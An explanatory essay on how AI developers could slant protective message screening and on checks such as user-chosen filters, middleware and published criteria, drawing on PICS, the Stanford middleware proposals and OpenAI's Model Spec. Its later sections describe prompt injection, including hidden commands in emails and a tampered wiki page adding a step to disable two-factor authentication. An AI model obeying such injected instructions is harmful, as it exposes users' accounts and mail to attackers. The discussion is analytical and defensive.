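# User-chosen filters, middleware and published criteria as checks on AI developers' control of protective screening

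## What is protective screening, and how could a developer misuse it?

Protective screening is the use of software to protect people from manipulation by inspecting the messages, posts and other material they receive. The software may block an item, attach a warning to it, rank it lower, rewrite it or replace it with a summary. Spam filters have done a crude version of this for decades. AI assistants widen its scope considerably, because an assistant that reads and summarizes someone's mail comes between that person and nearly everyone who wants to persuade them.

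The principal is the person or organisation the assistant acts for. The developer is the company that builds the assistant and, by default, supplies the filter, the software that makes the screening decisions. A principal who prefers another supplier's filter has to connect it to a mail service, an operating system or an assistant, and the company that owns that product is the host. One company can hold several of these roles. Google, for example, develops the assistant Gemini, runs Gmail's filters, and would be the host for any rival filter a Gmail user wanted to install.

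In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), described how he might live in a world full of skilled machine persuasion. Automated systems would usually look at a message before he did and tell him what effect it was likely designed to have. He would then skip it or read it forewarned. He considered a message suspect if a manipulator could foresee that reading it would lead him to do some particular thing for a reason he would not endorse. He argued that an equally capable defender could foresee the same. The system would explain the likely mistake if a message invited a false inference, or help him keep to his own preferred policy on threats if the message contained a threat.

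By Christiano's own account, filtering was only a minority of his scheme. He also expected to ignore unsolicited messages from strangers, and he wanted senders to put down deposits or accept legal liability, so that manipulation would be penalised even if the defender noticed it late. These measures all apply to the sender, but the company that builds the reading system has interests too, and a principal who relies on that system to explain her mail has little to check it against. The research organisation Forethought touched on this danger in a self-described rough note. Its *Design Sketches* (2026) describes feeds that select what a user will still be glad to have seen weeks later, and an always-on "guardian angel" that warns her before she does something she may regret. Forethought adds that closely related tools, "fallen angels", constrain or manipulate people's choices.

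### Products that already screen

Gmail, which has 3 billion users by Google's count, uses AI to block spam. In January 2026 it also began placing summaries at the top of long threads, as Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced. On 10 November, Google started extending the summaries to all adult users of Workspace, its package for employers and schools (Google, 2026). The summaries are on by default, and either the user or the organisation's administrator can turn them off.

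Another feature, AI Inbox, lists suggested to-dos and "topics to catch up on" in a separate view. Google first limited it to testers, then to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and opened it to two cheaper paid plans in May (Android Authority, *Gmail's fancy AI Inbox is coming to more users*, 2026). Workspace users in the United States began to receive it in October, in English only (Mehta, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*, 2026).

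Apple does something similar with notifications. On the Mac, it offers to summarise long or stacked ones, and a setting called Reduce Interruptions shows only those that might need immediate attention. In its guide to visionOS 27, the Vision Pro headset's software, Apple describes the same two functions, as well as ranking some notifications above others.

Early in 2025, Apple suspended its AI notification summaries for news and entertainment apps after several were false, including one claiming that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. Engadget covered the suspension in *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta*. Apple fully restored the summaries in iOS 26.

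Both companies present these features as help with spam, clutter and interruption. Neither claims that they show a user what a sender is trying to do to her, which is the hardest part of what Christiano describes. But a filter against manipulation would also need software that reads everything, scores it and shows a selection.

### From intake to log

A slanted filter withholds manipulative material on one side of a question more readily than equally manipulative material on the other. The slant can enter at any point from when a message arrives to when the filter records it.

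Some material never reaches the filter. According to Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, AI Inbox draws only on Gmail's Primary tab, so it misses anything Gmail has sorted into Social or Promotions. It also does not handle attachments or encrypted mail. If one side of a local planning dispute writes personal letters and the other sends a newsletter, Gmail may well put the newsletter in Promotions, and the day's topics will then omit its arguments without anyone having judged them. A developer with worse motives could exempt its own announcements, or its advertisers', from inspection. It could also leave the assistant's own remarks unfiltered on the grounds that they are not incoming mail.

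Scoring comes next. For AI Inbox, Google works out who matters to a user from the people she emails often, her contacts list and relationships inferred from the text of messages. That is a sensible way to rank a dentist's reminder, but it would favour the opinions of people she already talks to if it were used to rank arguments. A manipulation score is harder to get right because it has to estimate how far a message would move her for reasons she would reject, and the model has to learn what such reasons look like from examples that people supply. Labellers who find one party's rhetoric more sinister than the other's will unintentionally pass that bias on to the model. A developer facing new regulation could bias the model on purpose by labelling articles that support the regulation as fearmongering.

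Someone has to choose the score at which the filter acts. A lower threshold catches more manipulation but also more honest messages, and technical facts can't settle how to balance the two. The developer can set a lower threshold for a topic it cares about, or lower the threshold in the week before a vote, and describe either as caution. Using the same threshold for everything doesn't guarantee fairness. If the model gives higher scores to angry prose, or to a language it handles poorly, the filter will catch more of the messages from people who write that way.

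The developer also chooses what happens to an item that crosses the threshold. For its guardian angel, Forethought suggests a range of responses, from doing nothing, through a faint visual cue and a gentle question, to an explicit warning. With such a range, two messages with the same score can be treated very differently. A developer could warn about one side's messages, block the other's, and truthfully say that it had acted on both. Ranking a message low can also amount to blocking it if the principal reads only the top of the list.

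Rewriting and summarising are the hardest actions for users to notice, because they still receive some text. The non-profit AI Forensics invented 200 news stories, made four versions of each that stated a different ethnicity for the protagonist, and had Apple's on-device model summarise every version ten times. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that the summaries kept the ethnicity 53% of the time for White protagonists and 64% for Black ones. The figures were 86% for Hispanic protagonists and 89% for Asian ones, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*.

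AI Forensics also tested texts that left unclear which of two people a detail referred to. Apple's model invented a link in 15% of 900 such cases, while a Google model a third of its size did so in 6%, so a small model can make this error less often than Apple's does. The researchers used the interface that Apple gives to outside app developers, so their figures describe the model's behavior rather than anyone's actual notifications. Still, the ethnicity result is accidental slant, and it consists of omissions. *Jag har stängt av den här Apple Intelligence-funktionen i iOS 26*, a Swedish-language TechRadar review by a daily user, makes the related complaint that what the summaries show may be correct, but they often leave out details that matter.

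The developer also decides how much of the screening the principal can see. When Apple withdrew the news summaries, it also put the remaining summaries in italics, added a notice that they might contain errors, and let users switch them off app by app from the lock screen, as Engadget noted. In AI Inbox, Google puts a link to the original email beside each item. These features help users check what the software has shown them, but they are less useful for finding what it passed over. In Gmail, that means going back to the ordinary inbox and reading it. A developer who wanted to look open without being open might display only a running count, such as "four manipulative messages blocked".

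The last part of screening is the log. A useful log would record each item's score, the threshold, the action and the filter's version. A developer with something to hide can keep no such log, or let only its own staff see it. An honest developer might do the same to protect privacy, since a log of withheld mail is a record of private mail, and Forethought wants a guardian angel's data to stay on the user's device where possible.

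The log can also introduce its own bias. Google invites users to rate the items that AI Inbox shows them, but users can't rate items they never saw. If a developer tunes a manipulation filter on ratings like these, the data will include many reports of bad messages that got through and almost none of honest messages that were blocked. The ratings will therefore do little to correct a filter that already treats one side too harshly.

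### Ten messages

A small calculation shows roughly how large the effect is. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so even odds mean a 50% chance that the claim is true. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false.

Suppose a principal starts at even odds. Ten messages are on their way to her, all equally free of manipulation. Five favour the claim and each doubles the odds; five tell against it and each halves them. If she reads *F* messages in favour and *A* against, her odds become

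2^*F* × (1/2)^*A* = 2^(*F* − *A*).

If she reads all ten messages, five in favour and five against, her odds are 2^(5 − 5) = 1, and she is back at even odds. If the filter withholds one message in favour and three against, she reads four in favour and two against, and her odds are 2^(4 − 2) = 4 to 1, or 80%. Nobody has told her anything false, and her reasoning is correct except that she treated the messages she read as a fair sample.

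A small change in the scores or the threshold can produce that split. Suppose the five messages on each side deserve manipulation scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the filter withholds anything at 0.7 or above. It then withholds one message on each side. If the model overrates the messages against the claim by 0.2, they score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, and the filter withholds three of them. A developer could get the same result with accurate scores by lowering the threshold to 0.5 for that side alone.

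She could not notice this from her screen, because it would look the same in a week when the filter was even-handed. Suppose six messages favour the claim, four oppose it, and the filter withholds two from each side. She again sees four in favour and two against, and the counter again reads four blocked, but this time 4 to 1 is the right answer, because all ten messages would have led her there. To tell the two weeks apart, she would need the withheld messages or someone who has seen them. Asking a colleague helps only if the colleague's mail does not pass through the same filter. In practice the ten messages would also arrive over months, mixed with hundreds of others, and each withholding would look defensible on its own.

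This calculation somewhat overstates the filter's power. Real messages repeat one another, so losing three that say what she has already read makes little difference to her, and people don't multiply odds in their heads. But neither detail changes the direction of the error, and when one developer's filter serves millions of people, it pushes them all the same way.

### Switching the filter off

A user who suspects that a filter is slanted can turn it off, as users of Gmail's and Apple's summaries can today. This is a fair remedy when the worst that gets through without the filter is clutter, but it becomes a worse one as the persuasion the filter would have blocked gets stronger.

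If she also receives five manipulative messages, all in favour of the claim and each skilful enough to double her odds as good evidence would, then with no filter she reads ten messages in favour and five against. She ends at odds of 2^5, or 32 to 1, which is about 97%. If the slanted filter catches all five manipulative messages, it leaves her at 80%, while an even-handed filter that did the same would leave her at 50%. She is better off with the slanted filter than with none, so she should keep it if those are her only choices. Without a filter, rival manipulators might cancel each other out, but she cannot count on that, because the advantage goes to whoever sends the most messages or writes the best ones.

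This also gives the developer room to slant the screening. In the example, it has tilted her by two doublings while the outside world threatens five, so it could go to three or four before she would gain by leaving. The more dangerous the unscreened mail, the more slant she has reason to tolerate. She also can't easily judge when the slant has come to outweigh the protection. The computer scientist Wei Dai, questioning Christiano in 2021, doubted that people who ask an AI to guard their values could tell drift from progress.

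Two remedies would reduce the developer's discretion while keeping the filter running. One is to let the principal, or her organisation, choose the filter. She might set the rules or strictness of a configurable filter that the developer runs, or she might install middleware, third-party software that sits between her and the platform or assistant and selects or labels what she sees. The other is that the developer keeps control of the filter but must publish its criteria (the written rules, lists, thresholds and model settings that determine what it withholds) and let outsiders audit them. In the example of the ten messages, choice would let her run somebody else's filter over the same mail and compare the results, while an audit would have to find the one and the three.

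## What do proposals for user-chosen filters say?

The idea that people should choose their own filter is nearly as old as the commercial web. In 1995 lawmakers in several countries, including the United States, were proposing limits on online publishing, often citing the protection of children. At least 22 organisations responded with a plan for a technical standard that would let readers control what they received, so that governments would have less reason to restrict publishers. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, had the specifications for the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS) ready in early 1996.

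### Labels that anyone could publish

PICS gave labels a common format that any compatible program could read, but did no filtering itself. In *PICS*, Resnick and Miller (1996), two of its designers, compared it to a rule that sets where a label goes on a package and in what font, but not its content. Before PICS, a company selling blocking software also had to rate the web itself. PICS let one organisation publish labels and another sell the software, and users would pick one of each. PICS documents call a publisher of labels a "rating service", and W3C's specification let any individual, group, organisation or company become one. The current word is "labeler", meaning a service that attaches labels and leaves the user to decide what each label does.

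The sample label in Resnick and Miller's paper scores a document 3 for language, 2 for sex and 0 for violence. The labeler only assigns the scores, and each parent decides what to block. A parent who sets the language limit at 2 blocks the document, while one who sets it at 3 and accepts the other scores lets it through.

Labels could be embedded in a web page, sent by the web server along with the page, or supplied by a separate "label bureau". Outside labelers needed a bureau because it worked without the publisher's cooperation. In Resnick and Miller's example, the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation, could use a bureau to label hate speech on neo-Nazi sites.

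Most of the paper is about children and unsuitable pages, but the authors also imagined labels for people who posted on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Software could then screen out posts by authors with poor reputations, which is fairly close to a filter against manipulators. They suspected that even simple settings would be too complicated for some parents, and suggested that an online service might work with UNICEF to offer ready-made packages. Labelers could take donations or charge subscribers, or charge the online services that passed their labels on. They could also charge the sites they labelled, though this would have given them a reason to please the people they were judging.

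### The same filter in other hands

The best-known criticism of PICS came from Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, in *Tyranny in the Infrastructure* (1997). He accepted that PICS was neutral between viewpoints, since the Christian Coalition and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) could both publish ratings. But he objected that it was equally neutral about who installed the filter. A user could run it, but so could a proxy server (a machine through which an organisation routes its members' traffic), an internet provider or a state. He expected it to help China and Singapore "clean up" the net, companies control what their staff could see, and schools and libraries keep controversial sites from their patrons. He thought activists had missed this because they were watching for bad laws while engineers were building the means of control into the web itself.

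The ACLU made a similar argument in August 1997, two months after persuading the Supreme Court to strike down the Communications Decency Act, a law against "indecent" speech online. The ACLU's *Fahrenheit 451.2* describes a scenario in which everyone adopts PICS and one or two rating systems come to dominate. Browser makers build in those systems as defaults that block unrated pages, and search engines stop listing such pages. Finally, governments, still unhappy with what remains, make self-rating compulsory and mis-rating a crime.

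Some of this had begun. Microsoft and Netscape together supplied at least 90% of browsers. Microsoft's browser already used one rating system, RSACi, and Netscape had promised to adopt PICS. The president of the search engine Lycos had challenged his rivals to exclude unrated sites. A senator and a company that made a rating system had each proposed penalties for mis-rating. Only three rating systems existed for PICS, although its designers had envisioned many competing ones.

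The ACLU also gave the example of Kiyoshi Kuromiya, who ran a website about AIDS that explained safer sex in street language, with explicit diagrams, to reach as many people as possible. Filters would treat the site as pornography if he rated it "explicit", and filters that blocked unrated pages would block it if he refused to rate it. These defaults could block the site without any user having formed an opinion about it.

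The ACLU objected less to stand-alone blocking programs that a family installed on its own computer, because the family could switch them on and off and no outside company set the defaults. But it noted that most makers kept their block lists secret and that some programs blocked sites simply for criticising the product, so even a filter that users chose themselves could be slanted.

The libertarian magazine Reason considered the ACLU's scenario unlikely. It argued that the Supreme Court would almost certainly reject compulsory ratings, and that without government backing it was hard to see how the web could become as sterile as the ACLU feared. This is a fair answer for the United States, but it doesn't help readers in Singapore or employees of private companies anywhere, since the First Amendment does not bind private employers.

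### The designers' reply

Paul Resnick answered the critics in a document that he revised for two years. Lessig read a 1997 draft and called it "honest and clear", while describing himself as a strong opponent of some aspects of PICS. The version of August 1999, Resnick (1999), in *PICS, Censorship, & Intellectual Freedom FAQ*, splits filtering into six jobs that different parties can do:

1. choose the vocabulary of the labels and the criteria for assigning them;
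2. assign the labels;
3. distribute them;
4. write the filtering software;
5. set the rules for what it blocks;
6. install and run it.

Resnick wrote that a government could try to take over any of these, and he considered each in turn. His main defence of PICS was that censors have little use for interchangeable parts. A state that wants to block its own list of sites can buy a complete system from one vendor, which works as well as PICS, while a parent who wants to combine one group's labels, another group's rules and a third company's software needs a common standard. He therefore expected PICS to move some control from governments to individuals, though he said it was not obvious how much.

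He also conceded that PICS made it somewhat easier for a government to force publishers to label their own pages, and that it made compulsory filtering based on private organisations' labels practical when it would otherwise have been difficult. He agreed that cheaper controls would mean more controls overall, as with anything whose price falls. He acknowledged that a labeler with many users could mark down its commercial or political competitors, but hoped that monitoring and a variety of labelers would prevent this.

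The defence works better against Lessig's example of the state than against his example of the employer. A firm or a library has no national firewall and would readily buy the same convenient product as a parent. Resnick mentions in his own document that Boston required filters on all computers with internet access in public schools and on those meant for children in public libraries. Resnick and Miller had said from the start that the "supervisor" who set the rules might be a parent, a business or a government. A "user-chosen" filter could therefore always be one that somebody chose for somebody else. The same is true of an AI assistant at work if the organisation is the principal, because it then picks the filter that determines what its staff can read.

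In 1998 several of the designers of PICS and Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, published guidelines for using it well. *Statement on the Intent and Use of PICS* (Reagle and Weitzner, 1998) recommended that software tell users whenever it blocked a page, and say which rating triggered the block and whether it happened in their own browser or on a proxy, and if so, whose. Such notices would be much better than a counter that reads "four manipulative messages blocked". But they were only recommendations, and the statement had no official standing even within W3C.

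PICS did not last long enough to settle the argument. W3C's *PICS Superseded by POWDER* (2009) advised against developing any more software for PICS and pointed to POWDER as its successor. Archer (2011), who had worked on POWDER, told a man asking about labels that neither system offered any advantage for child protection, because the filters people used worked well without labels. The ACLU had seen part of the problem in 1997, when the web had over a million sites and gained hundreds more each day, too many for any organisation to rate.

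That difficulty applies only weakly to AI assistants, because a language model can read and label every message as it arrives, so coverage no longer depends on paying people to do it. Lessig's point about who installs the filter still applies fully.

### The Stanford proposal

The idea returned in 2020 with the Stanford Working Group on Platform Scale, which began work that January under the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. PICS was meant to head off government intervention, but this group was worried about companies. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale* concerns the political influence that Google, Facebook, Amazon, Twitter and Apple gained from their size.

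Fukuyama explained the reasoning in an interview with ProMarket (2020), a publication on competition policy. The largest platforms can amplify some political messages, suppress others and subtly steer people towards certain views. The group compared this power to a loaded weapon lying on a table, and the comparison holds even if no one has abused the power. Fukuyama said that people who approved when Twitter flagged Donald Trump's claims of a stolen election should consider that a conservative media empire might buy Twitter tomorrow and flag things in the opposite direction. (Elon Musk bought Twitter two years later.) A democracy should not depend on the good intentions of whoever owns the company. The argument applies largely unchanged to an AI developer's filter, since a scrupulous developer can also be sold or come under government pressure.

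He did not consider antitrust law a realistic answer. Splitting Facebook and Google into a dozen companies would solve the problem, but he thought it was not politically or legally feasible. Smaller remedies, such as stopping a platform from buying start-ups, would do little to reduce its political influence. He also feared that officials who could use antitrust for political ends would use it against their enemies.

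The group proposed instead that platforms hand over the curation of content, especially political content, to competing middleware companies that users would choose among. Fukuyama said the group had no preferred version of how much a platform would hand over. In the lightest version, the platform still selects and ranks posts, and the middleware company only adds tags such as "this is disputed". In the heaviest, the middleware company supplies the rankings and the whole screen, and the platform becomes a "dumb pipe" that stores and delivers posts. Fukuyama expected platforms to fight the heavy version "tooth and nail" because it would destroy their business model, and he worried that the light version might change too little.

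Every version of the plan had a funding problem. Fukuyama thought people would pay something for middleware, but too little to keep many suppliers in business. He therefore wanted laws that would make platforms open their APIs, the interfaces through which outside software connects, and share their advertising revenue with the suppliers. A new federal agency would set the technical terms and work out the revenue sharing. He added that the group would have abandoned the plan if Trump had won the 2020 election, because the agency would have done what the president wanted. Trump has been president again since January 2025, so by Fukuyama's reasoning the American version of the plan is now unsafe.

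Revenue sharing is also an awkward fit for AI assistants. An assistant funded only by subscriptions has no advertising revenue to share. If there is advertising revenue, a supplier paid from it would have a stake in the success of the host it is supposed to check.

Fukuyama thought platforms might cooperate. Dick Costolo, a former head of Twitter, had told the group that middleware would be a godsend, because any decision Twitter made about political speech angered half the country. An AI developer accused of slanted screening might be equally glad to let others do it.

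He was less sure that anyone could do the job. In *Radical Proposal* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), he reported the platforms' claim that only they could sort so much material fast enough, and said nobody would know until someone tried. His only working example was NewsGuard, a browser plug-in that rated the credibility of more than 6,000 news and information sources. He thought the lack of other examples might mean that consumers didn't much want such a product.

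Other scholars objected that middleware would not curb toxic content and might even increase it. In *The Future of Platform Power*, Fukuyama (2021) replied that the proposal was based on the importance of free speech and was the most politically realistic way forward. He had already conceded to ProMarket that conspiracy theorists would probably pick a filter that fed them conspiracy theories, and explained that middleware was meant to increase choice, not to block bad material.

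This makes middleware an imperfect model for protective screening. A person who asks an assistant to guard her against skilled manipulation does want it to block bad material, or at least to warn her. If she picks a supplier that does this poorly, she loses some of her protection, even though middleware has still achieved Fukuyama's aim of reducing the platform's power.

### The 2024 revision

In April 2024 the Stanford Cyber Policy Center and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, held a symposium to work out details that the 2020 report had left open. The resulting report, *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024), begins by narrowing the definition of middleware. In 2020 the term meant software and services that add "an editorial layer" between the dominant platforms and consumers. People had also used it for outside tools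 that a platform buys for its own moderators, which give users no choice.

Hogg and colleagues therefore consider only third-party middleware that users can choose. It must be open, so that outsiders can connect to a platform without undue restrictions, and composable, so that users can combine several suppliers for different purposes. Someone might take fact-checks from one organisation and a news feed from another, and use a third company's filter to favour sustainable goods in Amazon's search results. The report calls such services "delegated user agents", which act for the user in dealings with the platform.

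The report also distinguishes curation, which determines what a feed emphasises, from moderation, which deals with harmful content and rule-breaking. Protective screening involves both. The risks it lists include polarisation, echo chambers, harassment and loss of privacy.

Hogg and colleagues were more cautious than Fukuyama was in 2020 about what the large platforms would accept. Middleware on those platforms needs their permission, and most had not embraced it. X, formerly Twitter, had become less open, and Facebook had sued Power.com, a company that offered users another way into the site. Hogg and colleagues saw better prospects on newer networks such as Mastodon and Bluesky, whose designers had planned for outside services from the beginning. They also expected the European Union's Digital Markets Act to help, because it requires large platforms to let users move their data and to work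 with other services.

The report mentions AI only briefly, saying that much of its discussion applies to online shops and search engines, and "soon, perhaps, to AI agents operating on behalf of users". Applying it to AI agents is less simple than that suggests. A social media platform holds the posts it ranks, and middleware comes between the platform and the user. An AI assistant is already in that position and acts as a delegated user agent, but its developer also built the filter. Giving users a choice would mean opening up the assistant itself to outside filters. An assistant's filter would also read their private mail, whereas a social media filter mostly handles public posts.

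### One message, four kinds of filter

Suppose the principal belongs to a housing cooperative that votes on Friday on whether to sell its garden to a builder. On Wednesday evening, a man who says he is a neighbour emails her. He claims that an engineer has found the roof unsafe, that the board is hiding the report, and that without the sale every member will owe thousands by spring. Some of this may be true. He asks her to sign the attached proxy form that night.

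Four arrangements could give her a say in how the email is screened. She could adjust the developer's own filter, add an outside labeler whose advice the assistant displays, replace the developer's filter with an outside one, or own a personal model that reads her mail for her. The table shows who would make each decision.

| Decision | Settings on the developer's filter | Outside labeler | Outside filter | Personal model |
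|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which mail to inspect | Developer | Developer, which chooses what to send the labeler | Host, which chooses what to pass on | Principal, if her mail service gives the model access |
| How suspicious it is | Developer | Developer and labeler, separately | Filter supplier | The model, trained on her and corrected by her |
| Where to set the threshold | Principal, within the developer's range | Developer for blocking, principal for responding to labels | Filter supplier, or principal through its settings | Principal |
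| What to do with it | Principal, from the developer's menu | Developer, then principal once she sees the label | Filter supplier, as far as the host allows | The model, on her instructions |
| What to log | Developer | Developer and labeler | Filter supplier | Principal |
| Status | Exists for spam, summaries and notifications | Exists in browsers and on social media; a proposal for assistants | Exists for organisations' email; a proposal for assistants | A proposal, though people can already run smaller models at home |

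**Settings.** She has chosen "strict" for messages about money or votes. The developer's model scores the email at 0.6, which is above the "strict" threshold of 0.5, so the assistant holds the email and tells her. On "standard", with a threshold of 0.7, the assistant would have let it through. She chose the setting, but the developer chose its threshold and built the model that produced the score. This kind of control is familiar. Resnick noted in 1999 that AOL let parents switch its preset rules on or off for each member of the family, and Google and Apple offer similar switches today. Some newer classifiers go further and apply a policy that the customer writes.

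A strictness setting does little to reduce slant. With the overrated scores in the earlier example of ten messages, a threshold of 0.7 withheld three messages against the claim and one in favour. If she tightens the threshold to 0.5, the filter withholds all five against and three in favour, and if she loosens it to 0.9, it withholds one against and none in favour. Any threshold that blocks some but not all of the ten messages will withhold more against the claim than for it.

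A user might subscribe to an outside labeler, such as a consumer association. Her assistant sends the association an email she has received, and the association returns the label "urgent deadline, unnamed expert, asks for a signature", which the assistant displays beside the text. After reading both, she leaves the form unsigned and calls a member of the board. NewsGuard works roughly like this for news sites, and Bluesky lets its users subscribe to labelers. But NewsGuard rates sources, and source ratings would not cover a stranger with a new address. Labeling private email also requires the labeler to read it.

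The developer's filter is also still running, and if it has already blocked the email, she never sees the label. A labeler can therefore warn her about messages the developer let through. It can show her what the developer wrongly withheld only if the assistant also sends it the withheld messages and shows her the labels.

With an **outside filter**, the email goes to a supplier she has picked, which scores it instead of the developer's model. The supplier passes the email on with a caution if it scores 0.4, or holds it if it scores 0.8. This option is the nearest to Fukuyama's "dumb pipe". Many organisations already route their staff's email through outside security filters, though the IT department chooses the filter. In an assistant, the supplier would need to receive the full text before the assistant summarised it, and the assistant would have to hold back any message the supplier told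 it to.

**A personal model.** The most ambitious version, "Guardian Angels" (2026), is a language model that would imitate one particular person, including her personality, values and preferences, and keep learning from her corrections, unlike Forethought's guardian angel. Among other tasks, it would screen all her messages for sophisticated attacks. In the example, the model might have learned that she hates to sign anything in a hurry and would want to hear about an unsafe roof. It holds back the proxy form, tells her about the engineer's alleged report and drafts a question to the board. If she thinks this was overcautious, she can correct it and it adjusts.

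The proposal partly addresses the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your interests and not their own. A model that shares its user's values should have no interests of its own to pursue. It should also be harder to hijack. A general assistant has learned to follow instructions from anyone, so a hidden command in an email may work on it. But a model of one particular user would reject a stranger's emailed request for her passwords, because she would find it absurd.

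Neither argument is conclusive. An attacker could disguise an email as new information about her preferences. Her preferences may also conflict. Someone who gambles online may want better odds in the evening and want to stop the next morning, and a faithful copy has to favour one of the two. If she panics easily about money, a good imitation of her may reproduce that panic about the roof.

Users would also only partly own their filters. Ordinary home computers cannot run the strongest openly available models, so many people would have to rent a machine from a cloud company. The personal model would also start from a base model that some developer had trained. According to the proposal, a start-up is more likely than volunteers to build a version secure enough to use, with executives and researchers as its first customers. They would then rely on a company to maintain the filters modelled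 on them.

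## What do developers and platforms still control after the user picks a filter?

Suppose the cooperative member replaces her assistant's built-in filter with one from a consumer association. The neighbour's email about the unsafe roof arrives on Wednesday evening as before, and the association now scores it. But the company behind the assistant still decides what the association receives, how the verdict appears on her screen, and what the assistant tells her about the roof the next day.

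### The host's levers

An outside filter can score only what the host passes on. If the host sends only the subject line and the first 200 words, the association sees a worried neighbour's message but not the proxy form in the attachment. If the host runs its own spam filter first, the association never learns what that filter removed. The host also sets the price of each request, how many requests it accepts per minute and how much notice it gives before changing the connection. It can use these terms to make a rival filter slow, expensive or unreliable without refusing to connect to it.

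*Improving Social Media with Middleware* (Zuckerman and Brickman, 2025) proposes two rules to limit the control that platforms keep. Large platforms would have to give users a way to reach everything they are entitled to see, independently of the platform's own filtering. Platforms would also have to price that access at a reasonable multiple of its cost, so one that spends $0.0001 on an operation could not charge $1 for it. Both rules would also suit AI assistants.

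Even with the full text, the association would lack context that the host has. The host may know that the same letter reached 4,000 other mailboxes that evening under different neighbours' names, or that a dozen recipients have already reported the sender, while the association sees only one email from a stranger. Outside labelers on Bluesky are at a similar disadvantage compared with the company that runs the main service. A host has a legitimate reason to withhold these signals, because sharing them could expose other people's mail, but withholding them also gives its own filter an advantage.

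The host also decides which filter is on by default, which alternative is listed first, and whether customers see a warning when they switch. Companies pay heavily to be the default. Evidence in the American antitrust case over search showed that Google spent $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers. Search advertising made that spending worthwhile, so the figure can't be applied to filters. But if only three customers in a hundred change their filter, the developer's default still screens the mail of the other 97.

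Developers can also change what a setting does after a user has chosen it. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long one of its models spent thinking at two of the levels ChatGPT users could select. It also accidentally reduced a third, "Extended", which it restored on February 4, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A filter's "strict" setting could become looser in the same way, and users would find that much harder to notice than a quicker answer.

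Developers and platforms also have some control through the phone itself, because a button or spoken wake word opens one particular assistant before the user has compared any. Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, calls this "invocation". If the cooperative member has attached the association's filter to one assistant, but her phone's side button opens the manufacturer's, a hurried question about the garden asked through that button bypasses the filter. In 2025, a US court restricted Google's exclusive default contracts, including those for Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Srinivasan points out that the court did not address how assistants present information or how visible other people's material remains in them.

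Finally, the host decides how to display the verdict. Suppose the association returns "Hold: urgent deadline, unnamed expert, asks for a signature". The host could print that in full above the email, or it could show only a small grey icon or the sentence "A third-party service flagged this message; third-party services can make mistakes". That sentence is true, but most people would stop paying attention to it after reading it fifty times. The host could also print its own verdict beside the association's, stating in green that it found no problems.

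### Slant in the assistant's own answers

Everything so far concerns incoming messages. When the cooperative member asks her assistant what she should know before the vote, it writes an answer from her mail, a web search and its training. The association's filter plays no part in producing that answer.

In the earlier example, suppose the association's filter is perfect and lets through all ten messages, but she reads only the assistant's summary and treats it as complete. The summary covers four of the messages in favour of the claim and two of those against, so she ends at 4 to 1, as she did with the slanted filter. Comparing the association's filter with the developer's would reveal no difference, because this time all ten messages reached her inbox.

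A filter on incoming messages is even less able to correct a slant that comes from training. If the model has learned to describe property developers as realistic and their opponents as sentimental, it will do so even when she has no mail on the subject for the filter to withhold.

The cooperative member could ask a second supplier to check what the assistant produces. For a summary, she could send the supplier the summary and the ten messages and ask what was left out. That would work because the supplier can compare the summary with a fixed set of texts. It works less well for an open question, where somebody has to decide what a fair answer would have included. The supplier would also see her questions, which may reveal more than her mail. Srinivasan's milder remedy is for an assistant to disclose what it relied on and link to the sources where feasible. Links would let her check the six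 messages she was told about, but she would have to look for the other four herself.

The assistant can also lose a warning without anyone intending it. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the product cuts it down, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, acknowledges that the user may not know this has happened. If she discussed the email with the assistant on Wednesday, the product may have cut the association's warning by the time she asks for advice on Friday.

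### What users may change

OpenAI ranks every instruction a model receives. "Root" rules come from the Model Spec itself, and nobody can override them in a conversation. "System" rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products or groups of users. Instructions from businesses that build on OpenAI's models (the Model Spec calls these customers "developers") rank third, followed by the user's instructions and then by guidelines that even a hint from the user can override. A user can therefore change the assistant's tone, level of detail and many of its default behaviours, but not the rules at the top two levels, and the business that supplies the assistant can overrule the user on much of the rest.

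OpenAI says its model should comply if, for example, a shop instructs it to avoid bringing up competitors and to steer customers back to the shop's own products. It explains that it gives businesses broad latitude because it trusts that those that restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. That is reasonable for a shop but much less convincing for an assistant that an employer supplies, since staff can't easily take their work elsewhere and users may not know that such instructions exist.

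The ranking also determines whether the assistant must follow an outside filter's verdict. If the filter connects to the assistant as a tool, its output has no authority by default, so the model should treat "hold this message" as information and need not obey it. The cooperative member can delegate authority by telling the assistant to follow the association's verdicts. In October 2025 OpenAI clarified that models may sometimes infer this delegation from what the user evidently wants. A higher-ranking instruction would still override the verdict.

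This is good for security, because an assistant that obeyed every tool would be easy to hijack with hidden commands. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to follow security instructions on her company's internal wiki, but someone has tampered with the page to add a step that turns off two-factor authentication. The assistant should stop and ask. If someone broke into the association's filter, the cooperative member would also want her assistant to stop and ask before it started hiding the board's emails.

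Some of the reserved rules protect users from OpenAI itself. At the root level, the company forbids the model to pursue revenue or sales for OpenAI as a goal of its own. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also listed the principle that the model should not steer users with an agenda. These commitments fairly directly address the slant described above. But OpenAI writes, trains and interprets the rules, and it says its models do not yet fully follow them.

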